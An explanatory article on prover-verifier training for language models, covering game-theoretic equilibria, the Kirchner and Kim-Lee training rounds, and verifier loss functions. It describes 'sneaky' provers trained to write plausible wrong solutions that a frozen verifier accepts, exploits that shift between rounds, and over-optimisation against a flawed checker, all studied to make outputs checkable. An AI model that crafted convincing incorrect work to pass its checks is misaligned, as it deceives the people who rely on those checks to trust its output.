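# Training a verifier and a prover in alternating rounds, with the verifier frozen and the prover restarted each time

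## What are the verifier, the prover and the training rounds?

Prover-verifier training trains two language models against each other so that one model's solutions become easier to check. The *prover* writes solutions to problems. The *verifier*, usually a smaller model, reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Researchers train the verifier first, freeze its weights, and then train the prover to earn high scores from it. Some of the high-scoring solutions are wrong. Researchers add these to the training data for the next verifier, reset the prover to its starting weights, and begin another round. The main experiments with language models use school mathematics, where researchers can use a known final answer to determine whether a solution is correct.

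### One problem and two solutions

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) includes this problem: A librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today. How many books is that in total?

A correct solution takes two steps: 3 × 42 = 126 books today, then 42 + 126 = 168 books over both days. A wrong solution takes only the first step and gives 126 as its answer. Only its last line is false, because it gives the number of books for today instead of the total for both days.

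Kim and Lee trained a model to produce convincing wrong solutions, and it wrote this one after eight rounds. Before training, the same model had reached 168, said it was the correct answer, then added 42 again to get 210 and ended with a remark about how convinced the verifier would be. They trained its counterpart to write up a solver's answers clearly. By round eight, it no longer wrote out the addition, and its text goes straight from 126 to the answer, 168. The two solutions are therefore nearly the same until the last line, and if anything the wrong one is more coherent.

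A small verifier may well accept both. It has no answer key when it scores a solution, so it relies on features that correlated with correctness in its training data. These could be tidy steps, correct arithmetic or a final answer that matches the line above it. The 126 solution has all of these. To reject it, the verifier has to connect the words "in total" with a missing addition, which is a good part of solving the problem.

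Larger verifiers have the same problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's work. One verifier with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) but only 17% of those from a stronger one (Qwen3-32B). Their case studies suggest that weak models' errors are easier to catch because these models contradict themselves, while strong models reason coherently from an early mistake. Nobody had trained these models to mislead a verifier, so a prover trained to do so is presumably even harder to check.

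### Training a prover against a score

Let $x$ be a problem and $z$ a solution, including its final answer. The prover $\pi(z \mid x)$ is a probability distribution over solutions, and the verifier $v(x,z)$ gives a number between 0 and 1. A solution is "correct" if its final answer matches the known answer to $x$, regardless of its reasoning, so the solution that jumps from 126 to 168 counts as correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) already trained verifiers on this signal alone in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, but they used them to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

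*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trains one prover in two roles. In both roles, training rewards solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the *helpful* role and incorrect in the *sneaky* role. The roles share one set of weights, and the prompt specifies which one the model should play. An *exploit* is an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts, or a style of writing that gets such solutions accepted.

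The prover learns from the rewards through reinforcement learning. It writes several solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the prover's weights to make solutions with better rewards more probable. This stage uses only numerical rewards, with no demonstrations of good solutions. Researchers can't use the more direct method of differentiating the verifier's score with respect to the prover's weights, because the prover samples its words one at a time and sampling has no derivative.

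The method's weakness is that it strengthens anything the score rewards, including mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and describes one experiment in which the checker was deliberately made to reward responses containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of a set of arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. This is *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

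Researchers usually add a penalty that holds the model near its starting point. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In its common form the prover earns

$$\text{reward}(x,z) \;-\; \beta \,\log\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets the strength. The average of the logarithm over the prover's own solutions is the KL divergence. A prover pays for writing text that its former self would have found improbable.

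In prover-verifier training the penalty is weak. Kim and Lee set $\beta$ to 0.001, so a solution that has become a thousand times more probable than at the start loses only about 0.007 in reward, while one that breaks its role, such as a sneaky solution that is correct, loses 2. Kirchner and colleagues also call their penalty small. They kept it at the same strength when they trained a comparison model only for correct answers, and that model's solutions still became largely unintelligible. So the penalty probably does little to prevent exploits, and most of the protection has to come from the verifier.

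### From interactive proofs to a game between networks

The words "prover" and "verifier" come from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. In the 1980s theorists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a trusted but limited verifier. The simplest version appears in the older class of problems called NP, where the prover sends one message, a proof, and the verifier checks it quickly. For example, a prover could send the prime factors of a large number, which are hard to find, and the verifier could easily check them by multiplying them together.

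A proof system has to satisfy two conditions. *Completeness* means that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and *soundness* means that no prover can convince it of a false one. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the two parties with neural networks that learn their roles. In one task, the verifier must decide whether a 10 × 10 image contains a plus sign of a particular colour, but it can look at only part of the image. The prover sees the whole image and sends a message about where to look. Training always rewards the prover when the verifier answers "yes". If the plus is there, the prover learns to send its coordinates. If it isn't, the prover sends the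 coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and a well-trained verifier checks that patch and rejects it.

What they took from game theory is the question of who moves first. In a *Stackelberg game* the *leader* commits to a strategy and the *follower* responds to that commitment. The follower's *best response* is the strategy that earns it the most against the one the leader has fixed. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will play its best response, together with that response. With the verifier as leader, and $L_V$ and $L_P$ for the losses that the two players minimise,

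$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\, L_V\big(v, \pi^*(v)\big), \qquad \pi^*(v) = \arg\min_{\pi}\, L_P(v, \pi).$$

The prover's strategy $\pi^*(v)$ depends on the verifier's, and the verifier has to account for this when choosing its own. A *Nash equilibrium* requires only that each player does as well as it can against the other's current strategy, assuming that strategy stays fixed.

In the librarian problem, suppose a verifier can choose between two rules. One accepts a solution if all its arithmetic is right, and the other also requires that the final number answer the question. The two rules do equally well on solutions from an untrained prover whose only mistakes are in arithmetic. But a sneaky prover's best response to the arithmetic rule is the 126 solution, and it has no such response to the stricter rule. A verifier that leads and takes the prover's response into account picks the stricter rule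 before any prover has tried the trick. Anil and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the game has the right equilibria when the verifier leads and the wrong ones when the prover does.

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family and to problems with many possible answers. In the image task, the prover always argues for "yes", so it is helping when "yes" is true and deceiving when it is false. A word problem has one right answer and any number of wrong ones, which is why they needed the two roles. They also restated the completeness and soundness conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solution to every problem is correct and scores 1. Soundness means that every incorrect solution scores 0, whichever prover *of the same model family* wrote it.

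Kim and Lee changed the set-up because of the *legibility tax*, the accuracy a prover loses when it learns to be checkable as well as correct. They first train a solver purely for correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easy to check, an approach Kirchner and colleagues had proposed as future work. The translator replaces the prover, and its faithful role replaces the helpful one. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translator's solution *when it is correct*, so a system that gets some problems wrong can still be complete. Soundness now covers every possible incorrect solution, not just those that some family of models would write.

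No one can confirm either version of soundness for a neural network, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for approximations. They look for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and rarely accepts a wrong one that an attacker found with limited effort. The second condition is much weaker than requiring that no prover can get a wrong solution accepted.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews this line of work and observes that the games have mostly been used to train models. It contrasts them with self-proving models, where people specify the verifier by hand and run it on every answer the trained model gives.

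### What carries over from round to round

A *round* is one verifier training phase followed by one prover training phase. In the first round the verifier learns from solutions by the prover as it was before any of this training. Some of those are wrong through ordinary error. The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it in both roles. For the next round they add the new prover's solutions to the *data mixture*, the collection of solutions on which the next verifier trains. (Kim and Lee count a round from the prover's phase instead, but the order of events is the same.)

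OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the Kirchner experiments, shows how exploits can change between rounds. In its example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The sneaky prover of round 1 gets Shawna's age right but gives 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3 it computes Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, and the error is now in the interpretation of the problem. These two samples are hand-picked, so they don't establish a trend.

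Kirchner and colleagues *restart* both the verifier and the prover in every round from their *base checkpoints*, the saved weights each model starts with. Only the data mixture changes between rounds. Kim and Lee do the same. The verifier of round 3 is therefore a fresh model trained on a different collection of solutions from its predecessor's, and it lacks anything its predecessor learned that the new mixture doesn't teach again. Earlier rounds affect later ones only through the texts in the training data. The prover is restarted for separate reasons, mainly to do with which exploits it goes on to find.

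### The game, the algorithm and the test

Discussions of this method tend to run together the Stackelberg game, the alternating rounds and the attack on a frozen verifier.

The Stackelberg game defines which pair of strategies would count as a solution. It involves no rounds, checkpoints or data mixture, so someone could look for that solution in a different way.

Alternating rounds are an algorithm for getting near that solution. The verifier commits and the prover responds, as in the game, but each verifier trains on responses to *earlier* verifiers, whereas the game's leader chooses its strategy by anticipating the response to it. Anil and colleagues studied the same kind of game with another algorithm. They updated the two networks in quick alternation (in one experiment, five verifier updates for each prover update) and did not freeze the verifier for a whole phase of training. They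 aimed for a Nash equilibrium because the calculations for a Stackelberg equilibrium often required too much compute.

Anil and colleagues froze the verifier after training to test whether it had scored well for a bad reason, such as a quirk in the prover's messages that happened to go along with the right answer. They then gave the prover far more resources. In one version they kept training the prover, and in another they applied a numerical optimiser directly to its messages. Kirchner and colleagues similarly tested their finished verifiers by training new provers in the sneaky role only, which shared no weights with a helpful prover, and counting the training steps each needed to find an exploit.

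Testing a verifier adversarially works almost the same way as the prover's phase of a round. In both, the verifier is frozen while an optimiser searches for solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts. Training adds these solutions to the next data mixture, while a test uses them as evidence about the verifier. If a test finds none, a longer or better search might still find some.

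## Why should the verifier commit first?

In the librarian problem, moving first pushes the verifier towards the stricter rule. But the benefit of moving first depends on what the players know when they choose, and it largely disappears if the verifier can already judge every solution without help.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Take the losses $L_V$ and $L_P$ from before. A pair $(v^*, \pi^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower its own loss by changing alone:

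$$L_V(v^*,\pi^*) \le L_V(v,\pi^*) \;\text{ for all } v, \qquad L_P(v^*,\pi^*) \le L_P(v^*,\pi) \;\text{ for all } \pi.$$

Let $\mathrm{BR}(v)$ be the set of the prover's best responses to $v$. The earlier formula for the Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that there is only one. Often there are several, and some hurt the verifier more than others. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, assume the worst of them:

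$$v^* \in \arg\min_{v} \; \max_{\pi \in \mathrm{BR}(v)} L_V(v,\pi), \qquad \pi^* \in \mathrm{BR}(v^*).$$

Anil and colleagues assume that equilibria are unique, which avoids the question of ties. Ties turn out to matter in their own worked example.

When the verifier commits first, its best rule can be one that does badly against the prover's current strategy, if the prover would change its behaviour in response. The Nash conditions don't include that response.

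### Eight orders of play

In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier gives a probability that the answer to a question is "yes", and the prover always argues for "yes". The verifier's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the true answer, and the prover's loss is $-\log$ of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Each player chooses a strategy by fixing its network's weights.

They vary which player chooses first and when the players see the *instance*, the particular question to be answered, which gives eight orderings. For each ordering, they ask whether equilibrium is *necessary* for a good protocol (every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium) and whether it is *sufficient* (every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol).

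| Order of moves | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both players at once, then instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
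| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, then both players at once | no | no | trivial verifier |

The *trivial verifier* appears whenever the verifier sees the instance before it chooses its strategy. It can then pick the constant rule that gives the right answer to that one question. In the librarian problem, that rule is "accept only 168". The rule has zero loss but checks nothing, so half of the orderings are useless for learning to verify.

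*Flood-the-zone* happens when the prover leads and the verifier also moves before the instance. Suppose the verifier sees only the prover's message $m$, and let $q(m)$ be the probability that the true answer is "yes" given that message. A verifier that moves second does best by reporting exactly $q(m)$. The prover's expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(m)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}\big[q(m)\big] \;=\; -\log P(\text{yes}),$$

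where the inequality holds because $-\log$ is convex. The two sides are equal only if every message leaves the verifier with the same probability, in other words if the messages carry no information. With balanced answers the minimum is 1 bit. Messages that move the verifier to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 the other half would cost the prover about 1.74 bits. So a leading prover keeps the verifier ignorant even when the truth is on its side. This does depend on the loss being convex. A prover that cared only about its average acceptance rate would be indifferent, since $q(m)$ averages to $P(\text{yes})$ whatever it sends.

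The *coordination problem* arises when the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover gains nothing by sending informative ones, and if the messages are uninformative, the verifier gains nothing by reading them. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone, even though both could do better by changing together. A complete and sound protocol is also a Nash equilibrium of this game, but not the only one.

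Having the verifier commit first solves the coordination problem because the prover chooses after the verifier has fixed its rule. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier can choose a rule that is complete and sound. If it leads with any other rule, it is wrong on some instance, so its loss is above zero. Switching to the complete and sound rule would be strictly better, because the prover would then respond with proofs that the rule accepts. A flawed protocol therefore can't be an equilibrium when the verifier leads. Conversely, a verifier with a complete and sound protocol has zero loss and no reason to change it. The prover has no reason to change either, since it already convinces the verifier of every true "yes" and can't convince it of a false one. Every such Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and having the verifier lead selects the Nash equilibria whose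 protocols are complete and sound.

The two successful orderings differ in whether the prover chooses before or after seeing the instance. If it chooses before, it has to settle on a general policy, much as reinforcement learning trains a prover's weights against a frozen verifier. A prover that chooses afterwards can search for the most convincing message about that one instance. The theorem covers both orderings because no message, on any instance, can make a sound rule accept a wrong answer.

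### The smallest example

To prove that the game fails if the prover commits first, Anil and colleagues use a simplified version of the *binary erasure channel*, a model from information theory in which a bit arrives either intact or as a blank. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is the input itself. Only the prover sees the input. Its two policies are to send the input as its message or to always send the blank, written as message 2. The verifier can mix three rules: accept only message 1, always reject, and always accept.

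If the prover commits first to sending informative messages, the verifier's best response is to accept only message 1, which gives the verifier zero loss. But when the input is 0, the prover is arguing for an answer that the verifier gives probability zero, so the prover's loss is $-\log 0$, which is infinite. If the prover always sends the blank instead, the verifier can only guess, so it accepts with probability one half and both players lose 1 bit. Blanks give the prover the smaller loss, so it chooses them when it commits first.

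If the verifier commits first to the rule "accept only message 1", Anil and colleagues have the prover respond with informative messages, which gives the verifier zero loss. But the prover has no reason to prefer informative messages to blanks. Whatever policy it chooses, the verifier rejects when the input is 0, so the prover's expected loss is infinite. If the prover sends blanks, the verifier rejects a true 1 with certainty, and the verifier's loss is infinite too.

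The verifier can fix this by putting a little weight on the constant rules. Suppose it puts weight 0.98 on "accept only message 1" and 0.01 on each of the constant rules. It then accepts message 1 with probability 0.99 and anything else with probability 0.01. The prover's loss is now 3.33 bits if it sends informative messages and 6.64 bits if it sends blanks, so informing is strictly better for it. The verifier's loss is about 0.01 bits, and reducing the weight on the constant rules brings that loss arbitrarily close to zero.

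| Who leads | Commitment | Response | Prover's loss (bits) | Verifier's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | informative messages | accept only message 1 | infinite | 0 |
| Prover | always the blank | accept half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier | accept half the time, whatever the message | anything | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier | accept message 1 with probability 0.99, others with 0.01 | informative messages | 3.33 | 0.01 |

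The tie also disappears if the prover chooses its message after seeing the input. When the input is 1, the prover's loss is zero if it sends message 1 and infinite if it sends the blank. When the input is 0, the prover loses and the verifier is right, whatever the prover sends. Anil and colleagues add a similar doubt to the verifier's loss in training, to avoid what they call degenerate cases.

The third row of the table shows the coordination problem again. The prover sends blanks, which is a Nash equilibrium at 1 bit each. A verifier that moves first can leave this equilibrium by committing to use the prover's message.

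### The theorem for language models

Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for word problems. For each problem $x$, the helpful prover gives a solution $h(x)$ and the sneaky prover gives a solution $s(x)$. The verifier's loss is the average of its classification losses on $h(x)$ and $s(x)$, and it is zero only if the verifier scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect solution 0.

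The prover earns $r(v,q)$, where $v$ is the verifier's score and $q$ is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 otherwise. The theorem puts two conditions on this reward:

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \;\text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \;\text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A prover always gets more reward for staying in role than for breaking it, whatever the scores. Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score brings more reward. For example, a helpful prover that stays in role by answering 168 and scores 0 must still get more reward than one that breaks role by answering 126 and scores 1.

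By Theorem 1, if the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, completeness and soundness hold if and only if $(v^*, h^*, s^*)$ is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof also assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and it covers only problems that occur with positive probability.

One direction of the proof starts from a complete and sound pair $(v^*, h^*)$ and lets the sneaky prover write any incorrect solutions. The helpful prover receives the maximum reward, $r(1,1)$, and the sneaky prover receives $r(0,1)$. Because of soundness, the sneaky prover can't raise its score with another incorrect solution, and a correct solution would break its role and lower its reward. Since the verifier's loss is also zero, no player can gain by changing its strategy.

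The other direction starts from an equilibrium and takes the verifier's loss there to be zero. From this, each possible defect leads to a contradiction:

1. If $h^*$ is wrong on some problem, the helpful prover could switch to a correct solution there and earn more, by the condition on roles.
2. If $h^*$ is right on some problem but scores less than 1, the verifier's loss is above zero.
3. If some incorrect solution $z$ to a problem scores above zero, the sneaky prover could submit $z$ there. Its present solution either is incorrect and scores zero, in which case $z$ pays more by the condition on scores, or is correct, in which case $z$ pays more by the condition on roles.

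The reward conditions also solve the problem of ties between a prover's best responses. Against a complete and sound verifier, every best response of the helpful prover is a correct solution that scores 1, and every best response of the sneaky prover is an incorrect solution that scores 0, so the verifier loses nothing whichever ones they pick.

In practice, the reward doesn't meet the conditions. The version that Kirchner and colleagues found most effective gives $-1$ to every solution with a below-average score, whether or not it fits the role. A helpful prover can therefore be penalized less for a wrong solution that scores slightly above average than for a correct one that scores below average. They chose this version to prioritize convincingness over role, and say it helps training converge.

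### Where does the zero come from?

The weak step in the proof is the claim that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues state it without argument. Kim and Lee, whose proof follows the same lines, explain that a perfect classifier achieves zero loss, so a verifier that commits first must do at least as well.

This justification of the theorem assumes a verifier so capable that it doesn't need a prover. A perfect classifier of solutions to word problems can also solve them, since one could feed it "the answer is 1", "the answer is 2" and so on until it accepted. But Kirchner and colleagues describe their verifier as one that can't produce a solution without the prover's help, even with unlimited data.

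If a perfect classifier is available, it also matters little whether the verifier moves before the prover or at the same time. A verifier that moves at the same time still reaches zero loss, because the classifier is right about whatever the prover submits. The three steps above require only zero loss and a prover that can't gain by changing its strategy. Both conditions hold in any Nash equilibrium, so every Nash equilibrium would also be complete and sound. The coordination problem can't arise, because this verifier never depends on the prover's cooperation. Moving last would still hurt soundness, because a verifier that chooses after the prover needs to be right only about the solutions it has been shown and can accept incorrect solutions it hasn't seen.

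As Kim and Lee note, the equilibrium verifier doesn't have to be a perfect classifier for the proof to hold. It must reject every incorrect solution, but it only has to accept the correct solutions that the helpful prover actually writes. For example, it could accept only correct solutions in a fixed layout that it can check line by line, and reject all others, even correct ones. If the verifier's options include a complete and sound rule of this kind, committing to it first brings zero loss, and the rest of the proof holds. Anil and colleagues explicitly assume that such a rule is available.

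Under this weaker assumption, leading matters again. Suppose a small verifier can check solutions in the fixed layout but can only guess about others. If the helpful and sneaky provers both write free-form solutions, the verifier's best response is to score every solution at one half. Neither prover then gains by switching to the layout, because its score would stay the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier checks nothing. If the verifier leads, it announces that it will accept only the layout, the helpful prover adopts it, and the loss falls to zero, which makes the game equivalent to the erasure channel with longer messages.

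The other large assumption is that the prover can be "any deterministic mapping". That includes one that solves every problem correctly, however hard, and one that finds every way to exploit the verifier. It also lets the prover change its solution to one problem without changing the others, a step the argument by contradiction uses repeatedly. A trained network can't do any of this reliably. Its two roles share weights, and an update that improves one solution changes others. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and cover only a subset of all mappings, so their experiments don't match the theorem exactly.

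A limited prover weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, an equilibrium rules out only the exploits that some available prover would benefit from using, which may be enough for someone who only wants to trust models of one family. Second, completeness as Kirchner and colleagues define it is impossible if the prover can't solve every problem, though Kim and Lee's weaker definition avoids this difficulty.

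Kim and Lee prove in their Theorem 1 that equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol with a translator that always keeps the solver's answer. When the solver is wrong, the faithful and sneaky translators both argue for a wrong answer, and a sound verifier scores both at zero. The theorem drops the requirement that the solver be perfect, but still assumes that the translator can write anything and that zero verifier loss is attainable.

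### When the verifier is too weak

Suppose no complete and sound rule is available to the verifier. On some problems, every correct solution has an incorrect counterpart that the verifier can't distinguish from it, so the sneaky prover can always match the helpful prover's score. Under log loss, the verifier does best on these problems by scoring both solutions at one half, for a loss of 1 bit. If these problems make up a fifth of the total, the average loss is at least 0.2 bits.

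The verifier still has a best commitment in this situation. Moving first still lets it account for the prover's response and choose the rule least damaged by it. But equilibrium is no longer equivalent to soundness, because the sneaky prover can fool an equilibrium verifier. Since the loss is an average, the verifier may make errors on rare problems in order to do better on common ones.

Kirchner and colleagues' experiments with verifiers of different sizes only partly fit this. Training behaved much the same for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. At a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a limited model may be unable to verify solutions, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. The theory would predict that training fails when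 the verifier is too limited.

A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust from round to round, which the theorem doesn't predict, because in the theorem a wider choice of verifiers can only help. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. But the prover in the theorem already finds every mistake, so this explanation would have to apply to training, not to the equilibrium.

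### Approximate equilibria and more than one prover

Hammond and Adam-Day account for the verifier's weakness in their definitions, which return to yes/no questions and allow both kinds of error. A protocol has completeness error $\epsilon_c$ if the verifier accepts every true claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$, and soundness error $\epsilon_s$ if it rejects every false claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$, whichever prover it faces. They call the protocol *valid* if $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts with some fixed probability has errors that sum to 1, so a valid protocol does better than blind guessing.

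Hammond and Adam-Day show that Anil and colleagues' theorem fails once they allow these errors. They construct a decision problem that has a valid protocol, but where being a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid. This happens because the verifier's performance is averaged over inputs. If one input is common enough, getting it right matters most to the average, and the verifier may commit to a rule that does badly on the others.

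Their remedy is to make the players care about the worst case. In their game, which also lets the verifier and prover exchange several messages, the losses are

$$L_V = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad L_P = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s,$$

where each error is the largest over all inputs of its kind, given the strategies the players actually use. The verifier wants both errors small. The prover wants every true claim accepted and at least one false claim accepted as often as possible. They prove that a protocol is valid if and only if it is an *approximate* verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, one in which each player is within some tolerance of its best strategy.

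The tolerances are very loose. The prover's is 1 minus the smallest error sum that any valid protocol achieves. If the best protocol has errors summing to 0.1, a prover can be up to 0.9 away from its best response, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, and still count as being in equilibrium. Validity is also a weak condition, since a verifier that accepts every true claim but is fooled by the worst false one 90% of the time is valid. Complexity theorists can work with such a protocol because the verifier can repeat the exchange with fresh random choices until the error is small. A frozen network that gives each solution a single score can't reduce its error this way. So the theorem doesn't show that getting close to an equilibrium in training brings the verifier close to soundness.

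Worst-case losses are also hard to train on, because a finite dataset may not contain the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which minimising the average loss is good enough. Roughly, the worst case in the data must be close to the true worst case, and the rule that does best on average must also do nearly as well as possible on the hardest examples. They say that these conditions hold only for sufficiently regular problems. They also show that adding a third player to pick the hardest inputs leaves the equilibria of the game unchanged.

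They then add a second prover on the same side as the first, with the same loss, unlike the helpful and sneaky roles, which work against each other. The provers can agree on a plan and share random numbers beforehand but can't communicate once questioning begins, so the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. Because the provers can plan together, testing whether either one gains by changing its strategy alone would miss joint deceptions. The appropriate concept is therefore a *correlated* Stackelberg equilibrium, which here treats the pair as a single player responding to the verifier. With that change, the equivalence between approximate equilibria and valid protocols still holds.

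Each extension lets a limited verifier check a larger class of problems. With a single message from one prover, it can verify problems in NP. A conversation with one prover extends this to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Two provers that can't communicate with each other extend it to NEXP, which includes problems whose written proofs would be exponentially long. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee both use a single message, so their games correspond to NP. These results assume provers with unlimited computing power, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the guarantees don't fully carry over to trained models.

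In a practical test of the protocols, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and the task was to check whether Python programs met their specifications. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The conversational protocols, one with a single prover and one with two, improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. Neither model was trained by a method that looks for a Stackelberg equilibrium, so the gain is better evidence for letting the verifier ask questions than for letting it commit first.

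## What happens in one round?

In each round, a fresh verifier learns from graded solutions, and then a fresh prover learns to get high scores from that verifier. Kirchner and colleagues designed the algorithm. Kim and Lee later rebuilt it with two small public models, a prover with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion, and changed some parts because training was too slow.

### The steps in order

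Before the first round, the researchers prepare the problems and an initial set of solutions:

1. Collect problems with known answers and split them at random into two equal halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover.
2. Have the base prover write several solutions to each problem in the verifier's half. Grade them by their final answers and keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.

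They then repeat these steps in every round:

3. Load the verifier's base checkpoint and train it on the current data mixture to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
4. Freeze the verifier.
5. Load the prover's base checkpoint.
6. Take a problem from the prover's half, pick the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and have the prover write a batch of solutions in that role. Score them with the frozen verifier, grade them against the known answer, turn score and grade into a reward, and update the prover's weights.
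7. Repeat step 6 until a stopping rule ends the phase.
8. Have the trained prover write solutions to the problems in the *verifier's* half. Grade and balance them, and put them into the data mixture in place of some of the older ones.

Both models restart from their base checkpoints each round, and the two halves of the problems, the reward and the amount of verifier training stay the same, so only the data mixture changes. If the round 3 verifier is harder to fool than the round 2 verifier, the cause must be the new solutions in its training data, or chance.

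Kim and Lee store the solutions from every round and reuse the text, so they don't need to keep the old provers. They train the prover through a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original model unchanged, so restarting the prover only requires a new adapter.

Splitting the problems means that the frozen verifier scores the prover only on problems the verifier never trained on, so it can't rely on memorised answers. Without the split, a verifier trained on many graded solutions to the librarian problem could memorise that 168 is right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* reports that verifiers brought no benefit when the training set was small, and attributes this to verifiers overfitting to the correct answers before they learned what correct reasoning looks like.

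The split also probably keeps exploits that work on only one problem from reaching the next verifier, because in step 8 the prover writes solutions to problems it never trained on either. General exploits, such as leaving out the last step, will still reach it.

GSM8K, the original collection of school problems, has only about 7,500 training problems. Kirchner and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate more, so that a lack of data wouldn't limit training. Kim and Lee took 16,000 problems from a similarly enlarged collection, which gives 8,000 for each half.

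### What goes into the data mixture?

In the first round, all the solutions in the mixture come from the base prover, which Kirchner and colleagues prompt with two worked examples followed by the new problem. Later rounds add solutions from the trained provers but keep the number of solutions per problem constant, so each prover's share shrinks. If 16 solutions per problem were split equally among the provers, including the base prover, the second round would have 8 from each of two provers and the fourth round would have 4 from each of four. The old solutions are kept so that each new verifier also learns to reject old exploits.

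Kirchner and colleagues arrived at equal shares for earlier rounds by tuning. The shares were the main setting they adjusted, and they chose them for one verifier size by checking whether robustness increased from round to round. An increase at that size is therefore somewhat weaker evidence for the method. They used the same shares for other verifier sizes without retuning them.

Kim and Lee give more weight to recent provers, doubling the weight with each round. After three rounds of prover training, the base model and its three successors have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the newest prover supplies about 53% of the mixture and the base model about 7%.

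Kirchner and colleagues balance correct and incorrect solutions separately for each prover in the mixture. Otherwise the verifier could learn that solutions in the style of a certain round are usually wrong, and score the style instead of the mathematics. Any difference in style between the helpful and sneaky roles still predicts correctness, because most correct solutions come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role.

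The sneaky role makes it easier to find enough correct and incorrect solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues later sampled 128 solutions to each test problem, about a third of the problems in each round had only correct or only incorrect ones.

### The verifier's loss

The theory describes a verifier score $v$ between 0 and 1. In practice Kirchner and colleagues train a score $V(x,z)$ that can be any real number, and they train it on pairs of solutions to the same problem. The loss to be minimised is

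$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\,\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\log\sigma\big(s\,[V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2)]\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,V(x,z)^2\Big],$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z$ come from the data mixture. The sign $s$ is 1 if only $z_1$ is correct, $-1$ if only $z_2$ is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard way to learn scores from comparisons. If a correct solution scores 2 and an incorrect one scores 1, the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx 0.31$. If the scores are the other way round, it is $-\log\sigma(-1)\approx 1.31$. Training therefore pushes the correct solution's score up and the incorrect one's down. (Kirchner and colleagues print this term without its minus sign, which would reward the verifier for getting the order wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the standard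 form, with the minus sign.)

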